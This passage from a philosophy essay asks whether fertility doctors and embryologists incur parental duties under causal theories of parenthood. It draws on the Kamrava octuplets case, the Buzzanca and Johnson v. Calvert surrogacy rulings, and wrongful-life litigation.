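Whether a clinic is involved also seems to make no moral difference. Some laws treat sperm providers more favorably if conception involves medical intervention. In *Sperm, Clinics, and Parenthood*, Brandt (2016) argues that these laws are discriminatory and don't properly account for children's welfare. Hanna's conditions don't support such a distinction. A man who gives sperm directly to two friends acts for them as much as a clinic's donor acts for strangers, and he has a much better idea of how they would treat a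 child.

Benatar separates the donor from the doctor in a different way. He holds that people who are free to make their own reproductive decisions are responsible for the results, and so have a presumptive duty to parent children who come from their gametes. The donor uses his own power to reproduce, while the doctor helps other people use theirs. But Benatar regards this as a special feature of reproduction that causation cannot fully explain, so a causal theorist who borrowed it would give up the claim that causation explains parental duty.

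A causal theorist could also settle for a smaller duty. Brandt defends causal accounts of procreative responsibility in *Gamete Donation, the Responsibility Objection, and Procreative Responsibilities* (2020). Brandt and several other philosophers think that donors need not raise their offspring but must keep taking steps to ensure that they have a decent life. Brake's procreative costs are similar, and Prusak argues that in practice they come close to full parenthood. If donors have this duty because they helped cause the child to exist, doctors have it too. Porter accepts a version of this for IVF technicians, but most causal theorists would presumably be uncomfortable concluding that a doctor has near-parental duties to several thousand people by the time she retires.

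Hanna's comparison doesn't settle how to resolve the inconsistency. Someone who is sure that donors owe parental care could reject the exception for doctors and conclude that they owe it too. But people disagree far more about donors than about doctors, so it is more reasonable to give up the claim about donors.

### The owner of the lion

Under Weinberg's Hazmat Theory (short for "hazardous materials"), the donor has parental responsibility and the doctor does not. According to a 2016 review in Public Discourse, she compares eggs and sperm with explosives and pet lions. She argues that if we put our eggs and sperm at high risk of joining and growing into people, "we assume the costs." The owner of a pet lion is responsible for what it does, however carefully he built its cage, and a man is likewise responsible for a child conceived despite his condom. A man whose sperm someone steals is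 not responsible, according to Jensen's review of Weinberg's book *The Risk of a Lifetime*, whereas Moschella's genetic theory would make him responsible.

On this theory, ownership seems to exempt the doctor from parental responsibility, as Hanna's conditions do. The eggs and sperm in the laboratory are Nadia's and Paul's, and the doctor only handles them. Similarly, if a vet treats a pet lion and it mauls a postman the next day, the owner has to pay, not the vet. On the same theory, a sperm donor is responsible because the sperm was his, even though he produced it for somebody else.

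Weinberg needs a way to avoid counting the doctor as someone who procreates, because she also holds that people should procreate only if they want and intend to raise the child themselves. If collecting eggs and transferring embryos counted as procreating, fertility doctors would routinely break this rule.

Sperm in a freezer endangers no one. It becomes hazardous when it is brought together with an egg, and clinicians do that. They are therefore less like an ordinary vet than like one who opens a lion's cage in a crowded street because the owner asked her to, and we would hold both the vet and the owner responsible. Baron argues more generally that if the duty comes from voluntarily doing things that risk bringing a needy and innocent being into the world, it is arbitrary to give it only to the original owners of the material.

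Ownership might matter for another reason. *To Inspect and Make Safe*, a paper on the moral liability of property owners, argues that owners are responsible for damage their property causes when, and because, their taking ownership of it increased the risk to others. That fits a man who buys a lion, since his neighbors were safer before, but it doesn't fit gametes very well. A woman has her eggs from before birth, never chose to acquire them, and endangers nobody merely by having them. The risk increases when someone uses them, and in a clinic the staff are among the people who do.

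Hanna argues that a point like the one about donors also applies to the Hazmat Theory. An explosives delivery illustrates how it might. A driver who delivers explosives to a quarry has to answer for a crash on the way, but not for what the quarry does with them the following week, provided the quarry has a license and a good record. The same is true of the manufacturer that owned the explosives until they arrived. So if handing a dangerous thing to competent people ends the driver's responsibility, it also ends that of the former owner, who corresponds to the donor in this comparison.

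Weinberg would object that a child is unlike a load of explosives. She thinks donors have a responsibility to love the children who come from their gametes, and that nobody can transfer a responsibility to love a particular person. Parents can't do their part in celebrating a daughter's achievements, for example, by sending strangers to her music recital. Jensen doubts that this rules out transfer. He argues that a child needs the kind of love that parents give, but doesn't obviously need it from any particular person. Weinberg's argument also doesn't answer Hanna, because it is about transferring a duty, and on Hanna's view a person who acts for others with good assurance never acquires the duty.

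### The child who was not party to the arrangement

In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, Weinberg argues that parents owe their children care because creating them exposes them to life's risks. These risks last a lifetime, so she thinks the obligation does too. She compares parents with a doctor who saves an unconscious patient's life, which also leaves someone facing life's risks without their consent. She thinks the doctor's case is different, partly because the patient is already alive and partly because the doctor can presume that the patient wants to go on living. Saving the patient is therefore "more like acting on behalf of another than imposing risks on another."

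This defense doesn't help the fertility doctor. The doctor in Weinberg's example acts for the patient whose life she saves, and that patient also bears the risks. The fertility doctor acts for Nadia and Paul, but the risks fall on their child, who didn't agree to anything. Normally, an agreement between two people can't cancel what one of them owes a third. For example, a driver hired to speed past a school still owes the children there a duty of care.

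A causal theorist can answer that the assurance condition protects the child. Palacios-González quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that a parent who neglected a child would indirectly cause its suffering and death, having caused it to exist in a helpless condition. If the duty comes from this, a doctor who has every reason to think that nobody will neglect the child has exposed it to much less danger. The exception would then follow from the causal account, because it would depend on how much risk the doctor's act created.

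But assurance that the child will be cared for isn't enough by itself to excuse someone. Suppose Loretta is rich and has told Gaston, truthfully, that if she ever became pregnant she would love to raise the child alone. He has better assurance than most fertility doctors do, yet if the condom fails, many people would still say that he owes the child something. Now suppose that Loretta had asked him to help her have a child, and that he slept with her for that reason. Many more people would excuse him, although he did the same physical thing and the child was equally safe, because he was helping with her plan to have a child. So it matters whether someone is acting for another, and this depends on requests and plans that we can't reduce to causes or risks.

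We might instead say that the doctor has a duty and passes it on to the patients. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandt distinguishes transferring a responsibility from delegating it. Parents who send a child to school delegate her education, because they still have to check that she is learning and do something if she isn't. If the doctor only delegated her duty to Nadia and Paul, she would have to monitor the child until it grew up, and nobody expects that of her. On Porter's account the duty is less intrusive, but the doctor never fully gets rid of it, because a neglected child still has a claim against its makers even if other people have taken on the role of parent. The pollution example suggests otherwise, since we didn't think Ana had a special duty to clean the stream even after the company broke its promise.

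The remaining possibility is that the doctor has no parental duties because Nadia and Paul asked for a child and undertook to raise it, as a voluntarist would say. Baron's objection to non-causal limits then applies, and she adds that a hybrid theory will have the same problems if it still relies mainly on causation.

She is right that the resulting view is no longer purely causal, but a hybrid view may be easier to defend than she allows. If you break a neighbor's window and your insurer has agreed to pay, the agreement determines who pays, but there is damage to pay for only because you broke the window. Similarly, causing a child to exist could explain why someone in particular owes it care, while requests and undertakings determine which of the people who caused it to exist owes that care. Causation still matters because most people think Gaston owes support, even though he undertook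 nothing. The exception is not arbitrary, because it applies to factory workers and delivery drivers as much as to doctors.

The hybrid still gives the wrong answer about the doctor who treated the couple that had starved their children. She acted at their request, but they never undertook to raise the child she helped them have, and she had no reason to think they would. If we consider only causation, she is as much its parent as they are. If she isn't its parent, the reason may be that she was acting as a doctor.

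## The doctor who transferred twelve embryos

A fertility doctor who helps an unfit couple have a child does wrong, yet hardly anyone would say she should raise the child. A natural explanation is that she acted as a doctor, and doctors answer to patients and licensing boards for their work but don't have to raise the children who result from it. This is the professional role reply to the too many parents objection. Michael Kamrava, a fertility doctor in Beverly Hills, is a good test case because he did his job badly and more children exist as a result.

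### Nadya Suleman's treatment

Nadya Suleman was 21 when she first went to Kamrava. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fertility doctor who treated octuplets mother should retain his license, judge says* (2011), he treated her for more than a decade and helped her conceive all 14 of her children through IVF. In July 2008, when she was 33 and had six children, he used 16 of her eggs to make 14 embryos and transferred 12 of them. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's 2006 guidelines advised clinics to transfer no more than two embryos to a woman under 35 and to consider transferring only one, according to Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. The limit for the oldest patients was five.

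Suleman gave birth to eight babies on January 26, 2009, nine weeks early. Schiavone (2010) reports in *Doc Ock Should Knock Off the Knocking Up* that 46 doctors and nurses delivered them. All eight survived.

The Medical Board of California accused Kamrava of negligence that December and later added the cases of two other patients (Medical Board of California, 2011). One, a woman of 48, had conceived quadruplets after he transferred seven embryos. The other had an abnormal test result that he didn't follow up, and months later another doctor found that she had ovarian cancer. Daniel Juarez, the administrative law judge who heard the case, recommended five years' probation. The Board rejected this and revoked Kamrava's license, effective July 1, 2011. In Suleman's case, it found him guilty of gross negligence, repeated negligent acts and keeping inadequate records. Its decision, quoted by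 CBS News, said that he "did not exercise sound judgment" and should have transferred no more than two embryos.

Nobody proposed that Kamrava should be a father to the eight children, yet he had more to do with their existence than most fertility doctors have with any child's. Nadia and Paul would have had about the same chance of a baby with another embryologist. But a doctor who followed the guidelines would have transferred at most two of Suleman's embryos, and unless one had split, at least six of the eight children would not have been born. So Kamrava affected how many children Suleman had as well as which ones, and he can't say that another doctor would have done the same.

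Kamrava's lawyer, Peter Osinoff, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *California board accuses octuplets doctor of negligence* that Kamrava was following Suleman's wishes, that guidelines are not law, and that an arrangement satisfactory to both patient and physician should count for a great deal. Juarez partly agreed. "The embryos belong to the patient," he wrote, and she may direct the physician to do with them as she sees fit. But he still found that transferring so many embryos was grossly negligent. When Kamrava went to court to get his license back, the judge, James Chalfant, was much harsher. Fox News' *Bid rejected to reinstate Octomom doctor's license* quotes him as saying that Kamrava didn't understand what it is to "exercise judgment no matter what the patient wants."

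The defense also argued that the patients were partly responsible for having so many babies because they had declined fetal reduction, a procedure that ends the development of some fetuses in a multiple pregnancy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Eight Babies and the End of a Doctor's Career* reports that Kamrava had asked Suleman to agree to it in advance, but she refused when the time came. The Board would not assign a patient "even a scintilla of responsibility" for declining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California medical board revokes license of ‘Octomom’ doctor*. Suleman refused freely, after Kamrava had finished his work. If a later free act always broke the causal chain, her refusal would have relieved him of responsibility for the size of the pregnancy. The Board still held him responsible because avoiding such a pregnancy was part of his job.

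### Duties that belong to the role

On one version of the professional role reply, clinicians have their own duties instead of parental ones. Tim Bayne's suggestion that fertility doctors should act responsibly in their part in procreation fits this version. A doctor owes her patients competent treatment and an honest account of the risks, and she may have to turn some of them away.

Patients can't release a doctor from all of these duties. Millum quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argues that physicians agree to their special duties when they train for and enter the profession. They take on "the whole package," which society and the profession have negotiated over time, and no individual doctor may change it. Daniels was writing about doctors who have to risk infection, but his argument also applies to Osinoff's defense. Suleman and Kamrava could not decide between themselves that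 twelve embryos were acceptable. The profession can revise the package, and it tightened its guidelines after the octuplets' birth. The society's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021) states that the ideal result of treatment is a healthy single baby.

In Britain, section 13(5) of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires clinics, as a condition of their license, to consider the welfare of the future child and of any other child the birth may affect before they treat a patient. The Act originally mentioned the child's need for a father, which the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* changed to a need for "supportive parenting." A leaflet for patients by Lambert (2023), *The Welfare of the Child and Legal parenthood*, explains that the clinic must satisfy itself that it knows of no medical or social reason to refuse treatment. But even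 before the 2008 change, as Progress Educational Trust reported, new guidance told clinics to inquire further only if they thought a child might be at risk of serious harm, and clinics turn very few people away on these grounds.

Under such a rule, Kamrava would have had to think about Suleman's existing children. California's Board did accuse him of never referring her to a mental health professional, although she was a single mother of six. Juarez rejected that charge and the Board did not find him guilty of it, but Chalfant said he would have found him guilty. The Board therefore revoked Kamrava's license for findings about embryo numbers, records and a missed test result, which had little to do with whether fourteen children would be well brought up.

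Refusing to help create a child is an odd way to protect it. The mother's six older children would have existed whatever Kamrava did in 2008, so he could have made their lives worse. But most of the octuplets exist because of the transfer the Board condemned, so we can't easily say that a more careful doctor would have made them better off. The British rule makes more sense as a limit on what clinics may take part in. A clinic should not help produce a child whom nobody will support, even though the child could not claim that a stricter clinic would have left it better off.

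These duties are real, and the Kamrava case shows that breaking them can end a career. But professional duties don't automatically replace parental ones. A teacher whose daughter is in her class has a teacher's duties to the girl and a mother's duties as well. Doctors also aren't excused from parental duties in exchange for taking on professional ones. If they were, Kamrava would have become liable for the children's upbringing when he ignored the guidelines, just as a tenant who is let off a month's rent in return for painting the house owes the rent again if he doesn't paint it. Nobody thinks Kamrava became liable, so he must have been free of parental duties for some other reason.

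Kamrava was still acting as Suleman's doctor when he transferred twelve embryos, though he did the job badly. A bus driver who speeds is likewise still driving the company's bus, which is why the company disciplines him. One might object that the role protects only doctors who stay within it, and that Kamrava left it by transferring so many embryos. That misdescribes what he did, and it would also make him a parent.

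### Acts that count as taking on a child

The other version of the reply uses Millum's theory that parental duties, like the duty to keep a promise, depend on convention. He calls such duties artificial. A natural duty, such as my duty to make it up to you if I culpably injure you, holds whatever anyone believes about it. On his account, an act gives someone an artificial duty if it meets five conditions:

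1. She knows, or should know, that she is performing the act.
2. Nobody and nothing puts undue pressure on her to perform it.
3. She acts intentionally under some description. For example, she may intend to have sex without intending to conceive.
4. Her moral community understands the act as taking on the duty.
5. She knew, or should have known, that the community understands it in this way.

Kamrava met the first three conditions. He knew he was transferring twelve embryos, and he meant to. According to Fox News, he later said he had felt bound to do it because Suleman was so insistent, but he could have refused without much harm to himself, so this was hardly undue pressure. He didn't meet the fourth condition, because people in California don't understand transferring embryos to a patient as taking on her children. The same is true of what the 46 people at the delivery did, and Millum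 thinks it is true of donating eggs or sperm. So under his theory neither doctors nor donors take on the children, which avoids the inconsistency that Hanna found in theories that exempt only doctors.

Under this theory, what the clinician privately wanted doesn't matter. Millum describes a man who bids for a painting at an auction only to drive up the price. When nobody outbids him, he has to pay, because raising a hand at an auction counts as making an offer. Similarly, Gaston took on parental duties by having sex, even though he meant to avoid them. The theory handles his case better than Brake's voluntarism does. A fertility doctor who secretly thinks of her patients' babies as her own has no parental duties to them, because what she does is not a way of becoming a parent.

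It also means that the answer could have been different. Suppose a country decided that fertility doctors share parental responsibility for every child they help to create, and announced the rule a year before it took effect. On Millum's theory, a doctor who opened a clinic there afterwards would be taking on those duties. This isn't absurd, since she could choose other work. Few people would open clinics, and the country might well regret the convention, but Millum separates who has a duty under a convention from whether the convention is a good one.

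A convention that excused the patients would be more troubling. In a town with such a convention, people who commission a child through IVF would owe it nothing, and by long custom nobody else would have to take it in. Millum says in a footnote that the community as a whole is responsible for a child when no individual has taken on that responsibility, so the town would have to look after the baby. But the couple who asked for the baby would owe it no more than the local baker does. That seems wrong, since the baker could fairly tell them that they ought to do more than he does because they made the child.

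Millum could reply that the custom is unjust and that the town should change it, perhaps by making such couples responsible in future. But this doesn't explain why the couple owe more to the baby who has already been born. A causal theorist can simply say that they owe more because they caused the baby to exist. Millum's theory describes well how we sort doctors from parents, but it doesn't show that we could sort them however we liked. If custom alone can't free the couple of responsibility, it isn't clear that it can free their doctor.

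### What children can claim in court

Courts have had to decide what a clinician owes a child who would not have been born without the clinician's mistake. Their answers are legal, but they are some evidence of what people are willing to ask of clinicians. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a hearing specialist in California had told a couple that their first daughter's hearing was normal, when she was deaf because of a hereditary condition. Before they found out, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. Joy sued, claiming that her parents would not have conceived her if they had known.

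The California Supreme Court refused her general damages for being born deaf rather than not being born at all, because it saw no rational way to compare the two. But it let her claim the extraordinary costs of her deafness, such as special teaching and hearing equipment. One of its reasons was that the parents could already claim such costs, and a child's care should not depend on whether her parents were available to sue.

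The High Court of Australia rejected a child's claim altogether in *Harriton v. Stephens* (2006). Alexia Harriton's mother had rubella early in her pregnancy, which her doctor failed to diagnose, and Alexia was born with severe disabilities. Her mother said she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the infection. Six of the seven judges held that Alexia had no claim of her own, because a court could not compare her life with never having existed, or therefore find that the doctor had damaged her. On the same day, the court rejected the claim of Keeden Waller, who was conceived through IVF and said doctors should have warned his parents that he might inherit his father's clotting disorder.

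The courts disagreed about money, but neither considered making the clinician raise the child. Even Joy's claim depended on the specialist's negligence, whereas parents owe their children care whether or not they were negligent. She could also claim only the extra cost of her deafness, not the ordinary cost of food, clothes and school.

Courts have come closer to making a doctor pay for a child's whole upbringing when the parents sue. In *Cattanach v. Melchior* (2003), Australia's High Court allowed a couple to recover from a negligent doctor the cost of raising a healthy son born after the mother's sterilization. But the doctor was compensating the parents for an expense he had caused them. He had no duty to feed the boy, and if the parents had spent the money on themselves instead, the failure would have been theirs, not the doctor's.

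### Why a job is not enough

All this fits the professional role reply, but it doesn't yet justify the role. A job can't by itself cancel a duty. Suppose a company that makes incubators wants to test them by following embryos through to birth. It pays Victor, an embryologist, to make embryos from donated eggs and sperm, and it pays surrogates to carry them. Nobody has asked for the babies or plans to keep them. Victor has an employment contract, a professional code and an excellent safety record. When the first baby is born, he can't refuse all responsibility for it on the grounds that child care isn't part of his job.

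A state license wouldn't excuse him, because it would only make the state a party to the wrong. Infertile couples would lose something valuable if doctors at ordinary clinics became parents every time treatment succeeded, so it's fair to point out there that nobody would do the work on those terms. But that argument wouldn't excuse him either, because a benefit to adults isn't enough to cancel what somebody owes a child.

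Roles that release people from ordinary duties usually depend on what others are doing. A defense lawyer may keep quiet when a client privately admits a past theft, even though a friend who heard the same admission might have to speak up. We accept this partly because it is a prosecutor's job to make the case against the client and a court's job to decide it. If a country abolished prosecutors and left it to each lawyer to report the guilty, her silence would be much harder to defend. Similarly, a fertility doctor may help to make a child and then go on to her next patient because someone else is there to raise the child.

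This is Hanna's assurance condition again, but applied to the practice as a whole instead of to each couple. The doctor who treated the couple who had starved their children had no assurance about them, so Hanna's exception didn't cover her. But she worked within a practice that nearly always places children with people who want them, and when it goes wrong, relatives, adoptive parents or the state can take over. She broke one of her professional duties by treating the couple, yet the child still doesn't depend on her to bring it up. Kamrava's position was similar. Suleman wanted her babies and lived with her own mother, and the family received public money. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state would probably pay for the octuplets' birth, which experts thought could easily cost seven figures. California might reasonably have asked Kamrava for some of that money, but he would then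 have owed it to the taxpayers, much as the doctor in *Cattanach* owed money to the parents.

But the presence of someone else can't be all that matters. Millum discusses an idea he finds in Jeffrey Blustein's work, that parents are responsible for a child because other people expect them to look after it and so don't do so themselves. A midwife can stop caring for a baby because she can predict that its mother will continue. Millum objects that a mother could then escape her duty by announcing that she was going to leave, since everyone would know not to rely on her. So it must be true both that the parents are supposed to raise the child and that they probably will. Convention and the patients' request establish that they are supposed to, but a doctor can rely on these only as long as such parents generally do raise their children.

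To test this, suppose the doctor works on a remote island with no social services and no custom of adoption. She treats a couple who have told her they will leave without the baby, and a week after the birth they sail away. On Millum's view, the several hundred islanders, including the doctor, are now jointly responsible for the baby. Porter would say the doctor has to step in before the others because she helped make the child. I think most of the islanders would agree with Porter and take the baby to the doctor's house first.

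## The child whose commissioning parents separated before her birth

In 1997, when Jaycee Buzzanca was almost two, a California judge ruled that she had no legal parents. An appeal court reversed the ruling a year later. It held that the couple who had commissioned Jaycee were her parents because they had set her conception in motion, reasoning that is close to the causal account of parenthood. Neither court considered the doctor or the embryologist, who had also acted on purpose and without whom she would not exist.

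### Jaycee's six possible parents

Luanne and John Buzzanca could not have children. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), they hired a surrogate, Pamela Snell, to carry an embryo created from anonymous donors' egg and sperm. The appeal court's opinion, *John A. v. Buzzanca* (Sills, 1998), which lawyers usually call *In re Marriage of Buzzanca*, gives the dates. The embryo transfer was on August 13, 1994. John filed for divorce on March 30, 1995, and stated that the marriage had produced no children. Luanne replied on April 20 that they were expecting one, and Jaycee was born six days later.

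The trial judge, Robert Monarch, ruled out all six of Jaycee's possible parents, which left her with no legal parents. He had accepted an agreement between the lawyers that Snell and her husband were not the "biological" parents. Luanne had neither supplied the egg nor given birth, and she had not adopted Jaycee. John had not supplied the sperm, and if Luanne was not the mother, marriage to her could not make him the father. Nobody knew who the egg and sperm donors were.

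On appeal, John argued that Snell was the mother because she had given birth, which would make her husband the father. His lawyer added that if the Snells couldn't support the girl, the taxpayers should. Snell had once asked for custody, but by then she had told the court she made no claim.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judges Wade Into ‘Extraordinary’ Surrogacy Case*, presiding justice David Sills told John's lawyer that a man who orders a load of firewood can't refuse to pay when it arrives. In his written opinion, though, Sills did not treat Jaycee as something the couple had ordered. He wrote that the court was not enforcing the surrogacy contract and was concerned with the agreements only "as acts which caused the birth of a child."

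California law already treated a husband who consented to his wife's insemination with donor sperm as the child's legal father. In *People v. Sorensen* (1968), the state's Supreme Court had held that prosecutors could charge such a husband with failing to support the child, because the child would not have existed without his consent. Sills saw no reason to treat a couple differently when they consented to an embryo transfer into another woman's body. He concluded that Luanne and John were Jaycee's parents because of "their initiating role as the intended parents in her conception and birth." The court ordered John to keep paying support, which the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported would last until Jaycee was 18.

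John's one remaining point was that Luanne had promised to bear the burdens of raising the child alone. Sills assumed for the sake of argument that she had, but held that it made no difference because parents can't bargain away a child's right to support. He cited *Stephen K. v. Roni L.* (1980), in which a man claimed that a woman had lied to him about taking the pill. The man couldn't recover damages from her for the child he had to support, even though he had only risked conception. Sills reasoned that "a deliberate procreator is as responsible as a casual inseminator," so John was responsible for the child whose conception he had arranged.

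We can't tell from Jaycee's case alone whether parents owe care because they caused a child to exist or because they agreed to have one, since John did both. A voluntarist can say that he accepted the role of father when he agreed to the transfer, and that it was too late to withdraw seven months later. *Stephen K.* is better evidence, because the man in that case agreed only to sex. He was in Gaston's position, except that the woman had allegedly deceived him, and he still had to pay. This gives the causal account some support. But California's legislature also wanted someone other than taxpayers to pay for children, as Sills says openly, which is a reason to pursue men like Gaston whatever they morally owe.

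The same motive makes it striking that nobody mentioned the clinic, which could presumably have paid more easily than an ex-husband. John had good reason to name somebody else, and he even named Snell's husband, whose main connection with Jaycee was his marriage to the woman who carried her. The opinion mentions doctors only in passing. Under the insemination statute, a doctor certifies the couple's signatures and keeps the husband's consent on file. Sills also imagines a legislature that outlaws assisted reproduction and punishes the doctors, and he remarks that courts would still have to decide who the child's parents were, without suggesting that they might be the doctors.

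Yet the clinicians also pass the causal part of Sills's test. Jaycee would not have been born if Luanne and John had not agreed to the transfer, or if the doctor had refused to perform it. Sills's appeal to estoppel, the legal rule that stops people from acting in one way and then denying what follows from it, does distinguish the doctor from the couple. John asked for a child and then said she had nothing to do with him. The doctor never suggested that the child would be hers, so she can deny being the parent without contradicting herself.

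### Two women who could each prove motherhood

Sills took much of his reasoning from a case five years older. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but still produced eggs, and Anna Johnson, a nurse, offered to carry a child for her and her husband, Mark, for $10,000. In January 1990, doctors placed an embryo made from the Calverts' egg and sperm in Anna's uterus. By July, Anna and the Calverts had quarreled, and she wrote that she would keep the baby unless they paid the balance. Both sides sued, and Anna gave birth to a boy that September.

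California law accepted either giving birth or a genetic tie as proof of motherhood, but allowed a child only one natural mother. In *Johnson v. Calvert*, Panelli (1993) wrote for a majority of the state's Supreme Court that the woman who had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child was the mother. He wrote of the Calverts, "But for their acted-on intention, the child would not exist."

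Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, found this use of causation curious. The child would not have existed without Anna either. California's courts had recently replaced the but-for test in negligence cases with a test of whether someone's conduct was a substantial factor in the result, and nine months of pregnancy is clearly a substantial factor. Kennard suspected that the majority's argument was attractive because it resembled the law of ideas, under which a song belongs to whoever thought of it. But children are not property, she wrote, and a court should not order someone to hand over a child as it might order the delivery of a truckload of nuts and bolts.

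She is right about causation, and what she says of Anna also applies to the embryologist who fertilized Crispina's egg. Panelli makes a better argument almost in passing. Anna would never have had the chance to carry the boy if she had said beforehand that she meant to be his mother, and an embryologist who said the same would not have been allowed to handle the eggs. The Calverts didn't need anyone's permission to want a child of their own. This distinguishes them from their helpers by showing that everyone was following their plan, but it doesn't show that they caused the child any more than Anna did.

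Kennard would have sent the case back for a judge to decide which woman would be better for the boy. The majority replied that this confuses parentage with custody. Courts should first settle who a child's parents are and only then, if necessary, where the child should live. Whatever its merits when two women both want a child, Kennard's test is little help when nobody does. Applied to an abandoned baby, it would presumably favor the kindest and most capable couple in the county, but they could refuse, and we still wouldn't know who was obliged to care for the baby.

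The majority did consider a child whom neither the surrogate nor the egg provider would take. It said that treating the intended parents as that child's legal parents would best promote certainty and stability. Sills relied on this passage because it fitted Jaycee's situation almost exactly. The majority assumed that the intended parents could be found.

### If Luanne had left as well

A merchant whose customer disappears still has the firewood on his truck and has to decide what to do with it. Suppose that Luanne and John had given the clinic false names and vanished before the birth, that Snell, the surrogate, had given birth and gone home, and that the sperm and egg banks had lost their records. Jaycee would be in a hospital nursery, and the only people who helped to make her and could be found and asked would be Snell, who has refused, and the clinic's doctor and embryologist.

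On Porter's account, these two are makers and have had duties to Jaycee all along. Each must see that she gets care, and each also has a pro tanto obligation to parent her, which holds unless something outweighs it. Jaycee has a right against her makers to be cared for. That right is satisfied once somebody takes on the role of parent, and that person then acquires full parental obligations. The commitment of willing parents normally outweighs the clinicians' obligation to parent, but nothing outweighs it here because Luanne and John are gone.

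Porter separates makers from parents partly to answer an argument by Brake. In some matrilineal societies, a mother and her brother raise her children, and the man who fathered them has little to do with them. Brake infers that parenthood is a social arrangement and that no natural fact, such as who caused a child to exist, could determine who the parents are. Porter can accept that custom decides who fills the role of parent. In such a society, the uncle is a parent and the biological father is a maker. If the uncle and the mother died, the father would have to make sure someone took their place.

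The account has trouble with the actual case. Luanne wanted Jaycee and took on the role of parent. If that was enough to release the embryologist from her obligation to parent, it seems enough to release John from his. Both would still have to make sure that Jaycee was looked after, but she was. Yet most people think John owed her much more than the embryologist did. Porter allows that other factors make some makers more obliged than others to take on the role, and an obvious one is that John had asked for a child. But John and the embryologist both caused Jaycee to exist, so whatever more he owed her came from his asking.

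Clinicians would owe less under Brake's account of procreative costs, the compensation that makers may owe a child. For the sake of argument, she grants causal theorists that making someone needy is a harm and that every child has a right to a minimally decent life, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg claimed. Compensation normally restores the victim to where she was, as when I dent your car and pay for the repair. Nobody can do that for a baby, because babies can't be made to stop needing things. Her makers can only help her become an adult who can look after herself and make sure that her life is decent in the meantime, which doesn't require them to read her bedtime stories.

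Procreative costs depend on where the child lives. As Porter notes in explaining Brake's argument, a child born where there is no sanitation or schooling starts further below a decent minimum. Jaycee was born in a rich state with foster care and courts that arrange adoptions, so a doctor who got her safely into that system might have met her procreative costs in an afternoon. Where no such system exists, those costs could include years of food, rent and school fees.

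Perhaps seven people helped to make Jaycee, counting the couple, the donors, Snell, the embryologist and the doctor. It would be odd if each of them owed a seventh of her support. When several people together cause one injury, many legal systems let the victim recover the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then pursue the others. Procreative costs could work the same way. Under that rule, the doctor would have to cover all of Jaycee's needs if nobody else could be found, but if Luanne and John were found ten years later, the doctor could seek repayment from them.

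### Baron's three criteria

Baron doesn't think that clinicians acquire any such duty, even when the parents fail. She uses Porter's theory to argue that all causal accounts are in difficulty, because a plausible one would have to meet three criteria:

1. Identification: it names at least one person who has parental obligations to the child from the start.
2. Limits: it gives clear and plausible limits to who has these obligations, and the limits are not arbitrary.
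3. Demandingness: it doesn't place unreasonable burdens on people who aren't parents, or count as parents people who obviously aren't.

Baron derives two dilemmas from these. The first, her objection to non-causal limits, is that a causal theory either fails Limits or stops being causal. The second is that a theory can't meet both Identification and Demandingness. If causing a child to exist is enough to oblige one person to raise the child, it must also place a heavy burden on everyone else who caused the child to exist.

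Baron says that a theory doesn't fail Identification when a child's parents have died, so long as it identifies who would have had the duty. The same should hold if Luanne and John have fled. The simple causal account counts them as parents, but it also counts the other five makers, so it fails Limits. Porter avoids this by saying that people get parental obligations only when they take on the role. But nobody has taken on the role for Jaycee, so on this view nobody yet has parental obligations to her. She has several makers who each ought to become her parent unless someone else does, and Baron denies that this identifies a parent.

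Baron sets aside the case in which people are produced artificially, as in *Brave New World*, suggesting that the question of parental obligation might be redundant if that ever happened. The question still mattered for Jaycee, though her conception was not far from that case. A laboratory joined the egg and sperm of two strangers, and a woman unrelated to her carried her under contract.

Porter might reply that the clinicians' duty to parent never arises when willing parents exist. Baron answers that this makes who has the duty depend on willingness, which leads back to the first dilemma. She adds that the reply doesn't help when nobody is willing, because nothing then stops the duty from arising for every maker. Jaycee is in that position in the altered case, so the doctor who performed the transfer and an embryologist who has never met the couple would both have a duty to raise her.

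This is a serious objection to the duty to parent, but it is weaker against a duty to ensure care. Baron overstates the reach of Porter's view by listing matchmaking friends and pushy grandparents among the people it would burden. As Baron herself says earlier in the article, Porter's definition of a cause excludes them. The people it does include, apart from the couple, all acted in order to produce a child. Besides, our confidence that clinicians owe the child nothing comes almost entirely from cases in which the child has parents. We are sure that an embryologist needn't ask how a boy she helped to conceive is doing at school, but it doesn't follow that she may ignore a baby who has no one to care for it.

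### A duty that hardly ever falls due

Porter's best answer to Baron is that a duty clinicians almost never have to fulfil isn't very demanding. Abandoned IVF babies are rare, since people seldom go through IVF for a child they don't want. When a baby is abandoned, relatives or adoptive parents usually come forward.

Baron has anticipated this. Her objection to the claim that makers have an obligation to parent applies "even if the likelihood that they will have to fulfil that obligation" is small. She doesn't explain why the likelihood makes so little difference, but there is a good reason. Couples with young children often ask a friend to be the guardian named in their wills. The friend will almost certainly never have to act, but she still thinks hard before agreeing, because if the couple did die, the next fifteen years of her life would be very different. Some people refuse, and we don't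 think they have misjudged the odds.

An embryologist would be in this position with every child she helped to conceive. Suppose she helps with 5,000 births over her career, and one in 50,000 such children ends up with nobody to raise them. On these invented figures, she would have about a one in ten chance of having to raise a stranger's child. Many embryologists would look for other work if they faced that risk.

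Now suppose that the clinic only has to make sure that someone else can bring up the child. If an upbringing cost $300,000, the same invented odds would make the average cost $6 a birth. Clinics could each pay that into a common fund, and nobody would leave embryology because of it. Businesses often handle rare, expensive liabilities this way, which works because one person's money is as good as another's. One person's love and company can't simply be swapped for another's, so an embryologist who had to become a parent could not claim them from an insurer. The rarity of such cases therefore answers Baron's worry if the duty is to find or fund carers, but not if it is to be one.

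### More than a stranger owes

We still need to ask whether the clinicians have even this smaller duty, or only the duty any adult has to help a baby in danger. Suppose the hospital calls the doctor about Jaycee, and she says she only transferred the embryo and they should try someone else. Most of us would think worse of her than of a dentist across the street who also told them to try someone else.

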